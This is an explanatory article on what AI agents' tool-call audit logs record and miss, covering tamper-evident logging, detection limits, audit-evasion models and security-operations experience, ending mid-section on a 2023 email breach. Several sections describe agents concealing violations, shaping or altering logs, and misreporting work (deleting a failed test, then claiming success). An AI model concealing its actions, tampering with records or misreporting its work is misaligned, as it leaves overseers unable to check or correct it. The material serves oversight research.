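# What tool-call audit logs reveal and conceal about an AI agent's behavior

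## What a tool-call log records and where it is written

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out with tools and reacting to the results. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to real systems and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a structured piece of output that gives the name of a tool, such as a shell or a file editor, and the arguments for it. Most deployed agents have a tool-call log, a record of these calls, usually with their arguments, results, times and identities. Companies use these logs to find bugs, count costs, watch for misuse and work out afterwards what an agent did. How well a log serves that last purpose depends on which fields each entry holds, where the entry is created and who controls that place.

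### One tool call, from output to disk

When a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project, the harness sends the model this instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a call to the shell tool containing the command `npm test`, which runs whatever test script the project defines. The command has not run yet. The harness parses the model's output and checks the call against its permission rules, which may allow it, block it or require the developer's approval. If the call passes, the harness starts a shell, the operating system runs the test program, and the harness adds the printed text, including the error message, to the conversation. The model then calls tools to read a source file and edit it, and the harness writes the new version to disk. A second `npm test` passes, the model writes a closing message, and the loop ends.

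In this run, an edit call made the decisive change on disk, and its arguments contain the new text. The shell command, `npm test`, may also have changed the disk. A test program can write caches, reports and temporary files, or contact a server, and the command's text doesn't show whether it does. A side effect is a change like this that appears in neither the call's arguments nor its result.

A trace is the sequence of logged steps from one run. A transcript is the full text of the run, including messages, tool calls, results and sometimes reasoning text, which the model writes while working out what to do.

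### The fields of an entry

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* gives a complete entry for such a command. It describes how the software company recorded the coding agent Cursor on its own developers' machines. Cursor can start an outside program at fixed points in the loop, for instance before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic attached a script of about 280 lines that adds one line to a log file each time it runs. The table shows Elastic's entry for `npm test -- --watch=false` beside the event that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports when a tool finishes, and the record of a tool call in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data programs emit about their own operation. A span is its record of one timed operation.

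| Field | Elastic's Cursor entry | Claude Code result event | OpenTelemetry tool span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Session ID | Session ID, and an ID for the prompt that led to the call | None here; conversation ID on the enclosing agent span |
| Agent | Product, client (editor or command line), model | Model, on a separate event for each model request | None here; agent ID, name and version on the enclosing span |
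| User | User name, email address, host name | User and organization | No field |
| Tool name | Shell | Yes | Recommended |
| Arguments | The whole command line | Off by default; long values cut | Opt-in |
| Result | Empty | Success or failure, size in bytes | Opt-in; error type if the call failed |
| Time | 2 June 2026, 09:14:31 UTC | Timestamp and duration | Start and end |
| Approval | No field | Source of the permission | No field |

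The result in Elastic's entry is empty because the script wrote the line before the command ran. The entry alone shows only that the command was requested, so an analyst has to find the matching later entry to learn how it ended. Claude Code logs a result event only for calls that ran, so anyone counting result events would miss calls that the developer refused. Refusals appear in a separate decision event. Anthropic lists six possible sources for a decision, including a configuration rule, a one-time permission from the user and a rejection by the user.

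That field matters because "approved" can mean several things. *Advanced Configuration*, the manual for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, likewise describes a decision event that distinguishes approval by configuration from approval by the user. But at OpenAI, a second agent reviews some of the requests that would otherwise interrupt a person, and it can approve them itself (OpenAI, 2026). An approval in the log is therefore weak evidence that a person looked at the action.

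The user fields also don't always identify who made a request. Niemi, writing for Elastic, reports that every event from Claude Code carries a user's email address and an organization ID. But when a team addresses Claude in a shared Slack channel, the agent works under the organization's identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify the requester. Sequence numbers don't always match the order of events either, because the counter belongs to the running process. After someone resumes a session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one.

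### What the standard leaves off

OpenTelemetry's conventions are the closest thing to a common standard, and they require little. In the April 2026 version, a tool span must include the operation name and, if the call fails, an error type. The tool's name is recommended, as is the call's identifier where one is available. Arguments and results are opt-in, and both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The same is true of the messages, system instructions and list of available tools on the enclosing span, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The stated reasons for leaving this content out by default are storage cost, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content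 separately and keeping only a reference to it on the span.

The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026. In late August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The conventions do not create records by themselves, so the application's developers have to add logging by hand for any tool that automatic instrumentation does not cover.

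Product defaults are similarly cautious. Codex exports no log until someone switches the export on, and even then it redacts prompts. Claude Code's export is also opt-in and omits prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator enables them. When it includes arguments, it cuts each value at 512 characters and the whole set at roughly 4,000. With only the basic export on, the log entry for the test run above would record the shell command's size, how long it ran and that it succeeded, but not the command itself.

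### Five places to make the record

The same test run can leave records in five places, which differ in what they cover and in whether the agent could change them.

The nearest place is inside the agent's container, the closed-off environment where its commands run. Shell histories and the test program's logs and report files are stored here, often with details recorded nowhere else, such as which of 400 tests failed. They are ordinary files that the agent's commands can usually overwrite. Elastic's Cursor log, kept on a laptop with no container, partly shares this weakness. The harness triggers each entry, but the file is in the developer's home directory, and on macOS its owner can write to it until another program sends it to a central store. Cursor's commands run under the developer's account, so the agent can also change entries before they leave the machine, unless a sandbox blocks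 its access to the file. Elastic acknowledges that the file's owner can write to it, and treats it as a warning sign when a machine stays active but its events stop.

A log made in the harness records every call the harness passes on, as the model wrote it, along with the permission decision and the result returned to the model. It is the only record that holds the instruction, the reasoning text, the call and the result together. For a shell command, it includes the command and the text that came back, but not what the command's child processes did in between. Claude Code has a tracing mode, off by default, that gives each shell command an identifier so that programs built to use it can attach their own records to the same trace, but most of what `npm test` starts will not be built that way. The agent cannot reach the log of a harness that runs on a separate server. On a laptop, the harness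 and the agent's commands often share one account, so protecting the log depends largely on central settings. Anthropic lets an administrator fix the address to which Claude Code sends its logs, but the administrator has to lock the setting that turns the export on or off separately.

A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools, or between the harness and the model. Its main advantage is that the agent cannot edit what it stores. However, it records only the traffic that passes through it. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, a company that sells such a gateway, concedes that local tool work and calls that bypass the gateway need their own instrumentation. For example, a tool gateway would not record an agent running `npm test` on a laptop. It can record calls made over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, if the organization routes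 them through it.

If the agent then pushes its fix to a code-hosting site, the site also records the account, the time and the resulting change. This record is probably the best evidence available of the agent's effects on that site, and the agent cannot alter it unless its credentials include rights over the site's logs. The record doesn't cover the rest of the run, and it may not show whether a person or an agent was using the account.

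Host telemetry comes from the operating system, the network or the cloud platform, independently of the harness. It can show the processes that `npm test` started, the files they wrote and the connections they opened, all of which the harness misses. An agent would normally need administrator rights to interfere with it. Its weakness is attribution. Elastic notes that security software on the laptop cannot distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's own, because they run under the developer's account in processes the developer launched. OpenAI says such records mostly show what happened and leave defenders to work out why, so its security staff use them together with the Codex log. When host telemetry raises an alert about Codex, a triage agent looks up the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and the results in that log, and passes its analysis to a person.

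### The case for activity logs, and what investigators need

The argument for using logs for oversight is older than most of these products. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It argues for logs because an agent can take many consequential steps before anyone notices, and because some harms surface only after a long time and across many cases. Its example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company, with a bias that becomes visible only in aggregate. Logs would let investigators trace a harm back to an agent and to its user's choices. Logs may therefore have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use, and investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents when one continues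 another's work.

Chan and colleagues also noted that where a tool call is recorded affects what the log can show. The company that runs the agent can better see how a tool affected the agent's behavior, while the tool's provider can better see what the tool did to the world. They cautioned that if agents take over what people used to do, a log of the agent becomes a record of its user's activities, and they discussed limiting both the detail and the number of records that any party may see. Such logging does not cover someone who runs an open model on private hardware. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

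A year later, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) described how an investigator would use the records. Its approach draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace the chain of causes back from an accident. It distinguishes three kinds of cause: system factors, such as training data or a fault in the harness; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous task or a web page with malicious instructions; and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out the choice badly. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Within the activity log, the reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three kinds of cause. User prompts and the outside information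 that the agent received help to establish the context.

The OpenTelemetry defaults keep much of the metadata on this list and drop nearly all the rest. The omitted items matter in cases such as EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories describe the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues write that to establish why Copilot complied, investigators would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defenses.

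Even a full activity log would leave some questions unanswered. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Page snapshots from a browser agent may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Logs are also kept for a limited time, if at all. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Short retention makes it harder to investigate the slow harms that worried Chan and colleagues, because the log may be gone by the time a problem surfaces in the second month. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that developers can extend, with longer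 storage for agents in riskier settings.

### Four questions to put to a log

A log is complete if it has an entry for every event. Completeness depends as much on where events are recorded as on the log's settings. Even a log that works correctly can lack an entry for a refused call or for a child process started by `npm test`.

Integrity requires that a log entry be true and that it stay unchanged, and an entry can meet one condition without the other. If a log stores an agent's own summary of its work, for example, the summary may be intact but wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, makes the same distinction between how a record came about and how well it is protected against modification. The survey found little reporting of tamper-evident logs, in which later changes are detectable.

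Elastic's script leaves out prompts and model responses, partly to reassure its engineers, so the log contains no direct evidence of intent. Agents at Elastic constantly read `.env` files, where projects keep connection settings and often passwords, because ordinary work requires it. A theft of credentials could begin with an identical log entry, but the pattern of reads might distinguish the two. In Elastic's example, a machine that normally shows four such reads a day is worth investigating if it shows twenty in an hour, outside the project's directory.

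Chan and colleagues kept real-time monitoring apart from activity logs because monitoring can stop an action and need not store anything, while a log mainly serves people who read it afterwards. Volume makes it hard to read entries in time. Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in two months, or roughly 200 per machine per day. No security team reads that many by hand, so whether anyone sees an entry in time depends largely on the software that selects entries for people to review.

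## What a log can establish in theory

Software that selects log entries for review can use only what the entries contain. Better settings would fill some of the gaps in today's logs, but other limits apply to any log. Cryptography can expose later changes to a record but can't verify that the record matches what happened. When misconduct is rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. An agent that expects a check may also hide its misconduct better.

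### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. A hash chain uses such a function, H, to tie each log entry to everything before it. Beside the i-th entry, eᵢ, the logger stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the JavaScript repair has three entries: e₁ is the `npm test` that failed, e₂ is the edit to the source file, and e₃ is the `npm test` that passed. The logger stores h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

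Someone later rewrites e₂ to name a different file. A verifier recomputes each hash from its entry and the previous stored hash. Whether this check detects the change depends on how much else the person rewrote.

| Rewritten | Check of h₂ | Check of h₃ | Comparison with an outside copy of h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₂ | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| e₂ and h₂ | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| e₂, h₂ and h₃ | Passes | Passes | Differs |

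H is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can rewrite all three values. Only a copy of h₃ that this person cannot alter will then reveal the change. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the copy is 32 bytes long and covers every entry up to that point.

Cutting off the end of a log takes even less work, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a hash chain for records of how organizations develop and deploy models. Its verifier replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. They write that a replay confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can't rule out missing entries at the end unless the auditor gets the latest hash or the number of entries from another source. Their design leaves room for this,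 since they mention outside timestamping services as a way to strengthen the file.

### Keys that the logger erases

In the late 1990s two pairs of cryptographers, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, designed logs for a machine that an intruder may eventually take over. The machine starts with a secret key, A₁, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. The logger tags the first entry with a value that nobody could compute without the key. It then derives the next key with a one-way function, A₂ = H(A₁), and erases A₁. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme changes the key after every entry and also chains the entries together, while Bellare and Yee's changes the key at the end of each time period.

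Because each entry has a new key, an intruder who takes over just before entry 500 finds A₅₀₀. The intruder can compute every later key from it, and so can write anything from entry 500 on, but cannot run the function backwards to get an earlier key. The intruder therefore cannot rewrite entries 1 to 499 undetected, and the trusted party can check them by deriving the old keys from A₁. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity.

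The intruder can also delete entries 400 to 499. Forging a new entry 400 would require A₄₀₀, which no longer exists on the machine, so the log ends at 399, as it would if someone had switched the machine off. To detect the deletion, the verifier needs some other reason to expect more entries. Elastic, for example, treats an active machine with no new events as a warning sign.

An investigator often doesn't know when the intruder took over, and so doesn't know where the trustworthy part of the log ends. An agent whose commands run under the same account as the harness may have access to the current key from its first shell command, in which case the scheme would protect almost none of that run's log. The agent never holds the key if the harness runs on a separate server.

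### Trees and outside auditors

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the logger was ever honest. Its system has clients that submit events, an untrusted logger, and auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. After each event, the logger signs and publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the log's contents up to that point.

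The logger computes the commitment with a tree. Each leaf is the hash of one event, each node above it is the hash of its two children, and the root is the commitment. To prove that a log of eight events contains a particular one, the logger sends the event and three hashes, one for each level, and the auditor recomputes the root. Doubling the log adds only one level, so a proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB. A plain hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove the same thing.

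A second kind of proof shows that two commitments from different times agree about the events they share. It can expose a logger that drops its latest entries and branches from an earlier point, as long as someone outside holds a commitment to the dropped entries. Clients must therefore pass commitments to the auditors immediately. The auditors must compare them, because a dishonest logger could show different histories to different people. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering can't be detected if the log is never examined.

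Speed is not much of an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, whereas Elastic's 13 million events in two months come to two or three a second. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014). In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues describe a checkpoint that tests each of an agent's tool calls against a policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Even so, they found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

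None of these constructions can show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, which their tree then preserves like any other event. If a test program prints that all tests passed without running them, the harness records the message and the chain protects it.

They also cannot show that the logger received every event. An event that nobody submits leaves no gap in a chain or a tree, and sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry only if it was once numbered. Nian and colleagues met this problem when they tried to measure how much of a run a log covers, because an unrecorded step can look the same as one that never happened. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, but leave the question open.

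### When two behaviors leave the same record

If two behaviors produce the same log record, no detector that reads only the log can tell them apart. For example, Claude Code's basic export keeps a command's size but not its text, so a command that deletes a cache folder and an equally long command that deletes a source folder could produce identical entries.

Nian and colleagues prove a version of this for rules that a machine can check. For example, if a rule requires the user's prior approval for a certain tool, and no relevant entry has an approval field, the log cannot show whether a run complied, no matter how many events it holds. They say the result isn't deep, but it means that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

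More often the records of harmful and harmless runs overlap only partly. Let P(r) be the probability that a harmful run produces record r, and Q(r) the probability that a harmless run does. A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless runs it flags. A standard result in statistics limits the gap between them:

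TPR − FPR ≤ ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when harmful and harmless runs produce every record equally often, and 1 when they have no record in common. The bound holds because flagging record r raises a detector's true-positive rate by P(r) and its false-positive rate by Q(r). The difference between the two rates is therefore largest when the detector flags exactly those records that harmful runs produce more often, and the sum of P(r) − Q(r) over those records is the total variation distance.

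Suppose that 2% of harmless runs and 30% of harmful ones leave an odd-looking record, and all other runs leave an ordinary one. The distance is 0.28, which equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate for a detector that flags every odd record. If the organization can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless runs, the bound caps the detection rate at 29%, but the best achievable rate is 15%, reached by flagging a random half of the odd records.

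Summarizing or redacting a log can never increase this distance, and adding a field can never reduce it. A longer window can also help. In the Elastic example, an hour's count of `.env` reads is better evidence than a single read. The bound assumes an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly. An organization with few known cases of misconduct has only a rough idea of P, so its detector will do worse.

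### Rare misconduct

A detector can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 1999, using Bayes' rule. If p is the share of runs that are harmful, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(harmful | alarm) = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million runs, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. That makes 10,094 alarms, of which about 1 in 106 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person nearly 1,700 hours.

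Catching more harmful runs hardly changes this. Even if a detector caught every one, only one in 101 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 7.4% and 4.4% for two versions of an auditor, even without a criterion that pushed the rates higher.

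A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the flagged runs, almost half of the remaining alarms would be real, but overall detection would drop to about 90%. Two detectors that read the same log are unlikely to err independently, though, since an innocent run that triggers one will often trigger the other. Money for a second check is probably better spent on one that uses host telemetry.

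The base rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. At a base rate of 2%, two out of three alarms from the detector above would be real. The base-rate problem Axelsson describes is therefore a much bigger obstacle to finding a rare sabotage attempt than to finding everyday overclaiming.

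False alarms also affect deterrence. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to flag a firm's violations. In the model, a partial investment in monitoring can congest the review process instead of deterring anyone. When people must review each flag and have little time, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

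### Auditing an agent that can conceal

The analysis so far has treated the agent's behavior as fixed. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that responds to audits. The agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action and, if it takes the unauthorized one, how much effort to put into concealing it. It knows the probability of an audit and picks whatever serves it best. The provider commits in advance to a random audit rule and sets the size of the sanction through the agent's training objective.

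A stripped-down version is enough to derive the main result. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation compared with authorized work, a the probability of an audit, and s the sanction. At concealment level c, an audit finds the violation with probability q(c), and concealment costs the agent k(c). A violation is then worth

g − a × s × q(c) − k(c)

An agent that violates will choose c to keep its expected losses, a × s × q(c) + k(c), as low as possible. Suppose c is the best choice at audit probability a, and c′ is the best choice at a higher probability a′. Neither choice can be improved on in its own setting, so

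a × s × q(c) + k(c) ≤ a × s × q(c′) + k(c′)

a′ × s × q(c′) + k(c′) ≤ a′ × s × q(c) + k(c)

Adding the two lines and canceling the costs gives (a′ − a) × s × (q(c′) − q(c)) ≤ 0. Since a′ is larger than a, q(c′) cannot exceed q(c). Agents that still violate under more auditing therefore hide at least as well as before. More auditing also raises the lowest loss an agent can achieve, so agents with small gains stop violating.

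Suppose the sanction is 10 and an audit always finds an unconcealed violation. Concealing the violation lowers the violator's payoff by 2 but cuts the chance that an audit finds it to 10%.

| Audit probability | Expected loss, open | Expected loss, concealed | An agent violates if its gain exceeds | Chance of catching a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 20% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

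Two agents with gains of 2.2 and 4 both violate openly when the provider audits 20% of runs, and the provider can expect to catch 0.4 violations. At 50%, the first agent stops and the second starts concealing, so the expected catch is 0.05. Violations have fallen by half but detected violations by seven-eighths, so a provider that judged the policy by its detections would greatly overestimate the improvement.

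A provider can scale the sanctions in an agent's objective, whereas companies usually can't fine people without limit. In the example, a sanction above 2,000 would deter the agent with a gain of 4 even if the provider audited only 1% of runs. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the provider can scale the sanction.

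If the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 2, violating would still leave it 2 ahead at any sanction and any audit rate. If it could instead give up 1 to learn whether an audit was coming, it would violate only when none was. It would then gain on average unless the provider audited at least 75% of runs, regardless of the size of the sanction. Rare audits with severe sanctions are thus the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates how the checks work.

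The provider can also reduce the gain from a violation by giving the agent some credit for stopping when a task has no authorized solution. Without that credit, an agent that can lose only the task's reward has no reason to stop, as long as the attempt itself has no downside.

### Whether trained agents fit the model

The model assumes that the agent calculates, which a language model may not do. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction might not change how an AI agent ranks its actions, and that an agent using the provider's resources might give up nothing to conceal what it did. The second point undermines deterrence in particular, because when the agent can erase the evidence, the model relies on the agent having to give something up to do so.

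Training could produce the same pattern without any calculation. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats a training penalty on detected cheating as a form of natural selection. In its mathematical model, the penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating, provided that concealment reduces the system's reward by less than the penalty would and still leaves it with more than honest work would. On unsolvable tasks where cheating and hiding take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment. Hochberg finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task is unsolvable, does not always select for concealment.

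Some experimental evidence indicates that models respond to audit rules when the incentives are explicit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors influenced their answers. Models that saw an explicit table of rewards left factors out when the chance of a check depended on their own report, and reported truthfully when it did not. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, making 10% of the checking independent of the report restored about 98% of truthful reporting. For logs, this suggests choosing at least some runs for review by a method that ignores what the agent wrote.

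Few deployed agents see a table of rewards. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks in a closed container and recorded every action from outside it. The agents that cheated almost always recognized the conflict in their reasoning text, but only a third considered whether they would be caught. Cheating and concealment could also occur separately in the experiment, whereas Gans and Holden's agent always chooses them together.

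The provider may not fit the model either. Gans and Holden assume that it keeps to its audit rule, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which human inspectors checked less often when punishments were higher. The prediction that penalties favor better-hidden violations seems fairly robust, because it follows from both calculation and selection. The claim that very large sanctions make rare audits sufficient is less well supported, because it depends on the agent responding to the size of a sanction it may never have experienced in training.

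### Four ways an agent can shape its record

An agent influences its record first of all by choosing its actions. Several sequences of tool calls may lead to the same result, and some look more like ordinary work than others. An agent that favors the ordinary-looking sequences brings P closer to Q, which lowers the limit on how well any detector can perform. Some harms leave the agent less choice because they require a distinctive step. To send a file to an outsider, for instance, an agent has to use a channel out of the organization, and a log that covers that channel can still reveal the transfer.

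An agent also describes what it does in its reasoning text, messages and closing summary. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the integration tests. Descriptions can also be revealing. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which agents recommended suppliers that lacked a required certification. In 96% of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning text. In the rest, it argued only from cost, quality or delivery, so someone reviewing the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong. The share of violations in which the agent didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models and was unrelated to how often a model broke the rule.

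A log misses anything an agent does through a tool that bypasses the gateway, or through a program it starts whose actions the harness doesn't record. The agent may use these only because they are the quickest way to finish the task. A log's design can also leave out information an auditor needs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and tries again with a person's approval. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working around the policy.

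Finally, an agent with enough access can change the record itself. Hash chains, erased keys and outside commitments address only this kind of influence, and they work best when the agent cannot write to the log at all. Agents may try to change logs even when it gains them little. In the July 2026 incident that Gans and Holden analyze, some of OpenAI's agents tried to modify local logs that were not the authoritative record.

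## What security monitoring and insider cases have shown about logs

Organizations searched activity logs for misconduct long before AI agents existed. Security monitoring teams mostly look for outsiders who have broken in, while insider-threat teams look for people who misuse their legitimate access. In both fields, misconduct is rare and the people responsible try to hide it. Measurements and official inquiries from these fields show fairly concretely where logs helped and where they failed.

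### How a SIEM turns events into alarms

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Its main tool is usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from laptops, servers and network equipment in one place, searches them and raises alerts. The SOC also adds background data to the SIEM, such as vulnerability scan results.

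These sources use different formats, so the SIEM normalizes the entries by translating them into common fields. For example, a Cursor log may identify a developer by email address while the laptop's operating system records an account name. Once the SIEM maps both to the same person, one search covers both records. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. If someone enters the wrong time zone for a source, its events will appear hours out of order.

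A correlation rule describes a combination of events that should raise an alarm. For coding agents, a rule might match when a machine reads `.env` files 20 times in an hour and then connects to an address that nobody in the company has contacted before. Either event could be innocent by itself. When the rule matches, an analyst triages the alarm, deciding whether to close it, investigate further or pass it to a more senior colleague. Many security operations centers have a playbook for these steps.

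For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain, and found that people do much of the work around the software. They choose which logs to collect, write the rules, set the thresholds and review old alarms to reduce noise. Their judgments depend heavily on knowing the organization. At one SOC, analysts spent time on a burst of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them, even though the networking team sat beside them.

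### What the alarms turn out to be

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate of how many of their SOC's alarms were false positives. In a survey of 20 practitioners that preceded the interviews, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 1 in 4.

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues had earlier interviewed SOC staff who did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues trace much of the contradiction to how "false positive" is defined. Their interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity was legitimate. One customer sells a product called a "drop table". The name is also a database command that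 deletes a table, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack.

Many alarms about agents will probably be benign triggers too, such as those from a rule that flags every read of a `.env` file. The log entry is accurate, so recording the event more precisely won't help the analyst, who needs to know why the agent read the file.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how common each of these kinds of alert is at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has over 17,000 active users and a nine-person security operations center (SOC). They analyzed 115 million alerts that its network monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022, and the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. They also identified the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards where they could.

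| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The share of benign triggers is a lower bound, because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts may include attacks that the SOC missed.

A single attack can set off many alerts, so the 0.01% figure is easy to misread. Three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts in the first row, and one of them produced 1,101. That attack began in November 2021, when an attacker entered a database server through a username that had no password. Two minutes later, at 03:44, the server began scanning other machines and the first alert went off. Over a thousand more followed before an analyst recognized the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. The break-in itself set off no alert, and Yang and colleagues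 note that an attacker who stayed dormant afterwards could have been hard to detect. In another of the three attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off one alert on a day with nearly 25,000.

Eleven attacks succeeded during the years the alert data covers, and the monitoring tool led the SOC to seven of them. Account owners, other staff or other tools found the other four. In all four, the attacker had taken over a user's account, and most of these attackers then did things that barely stood out on the network, such as copying credentials or sending a few phishing emails.

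The volume of alerts also leads SOCs to discard evidence. The monitoring tool would summarize a scan of 200 machines as a single alert, without listing the machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts until they checked the raw connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years because they are so large. For two of the 11 attacks, the SOC's reports mention alerts that the researchers could not find in the log.

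The security operations center discovered about two-thirds of attacks on the day they began, but working out what had happened took an average of 53 days in the 28 cases with usable dates. Even then, only 54% of the 227 reports give a time when the attack started. These figures come from one research center with an unusually open network and leave out alerts from software on individual machines, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

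*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules create significantly more unnecessary work for analysts when they rely on indirect signs of an attack, put no limit on repeated alerts or fail to separate successful attacks from failed ones. General rules, which people write to catch more attacks, also add to the workload. One SOC reduced its workload without losing coverage by following better design principles for its rules.

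Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem, and why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports that 83% of the decisions were correct, but the employees rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but the result suggests caution about treating the note on a closed alarm as evidence of what happened, or as training data for a model meant to take over triage.

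### The theft of government email in 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators link to China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and about 500 individuals. It took around 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, which show a mail server that a user has logged in. With the key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the group could forge tokens and read mail as if it were the user. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US account.

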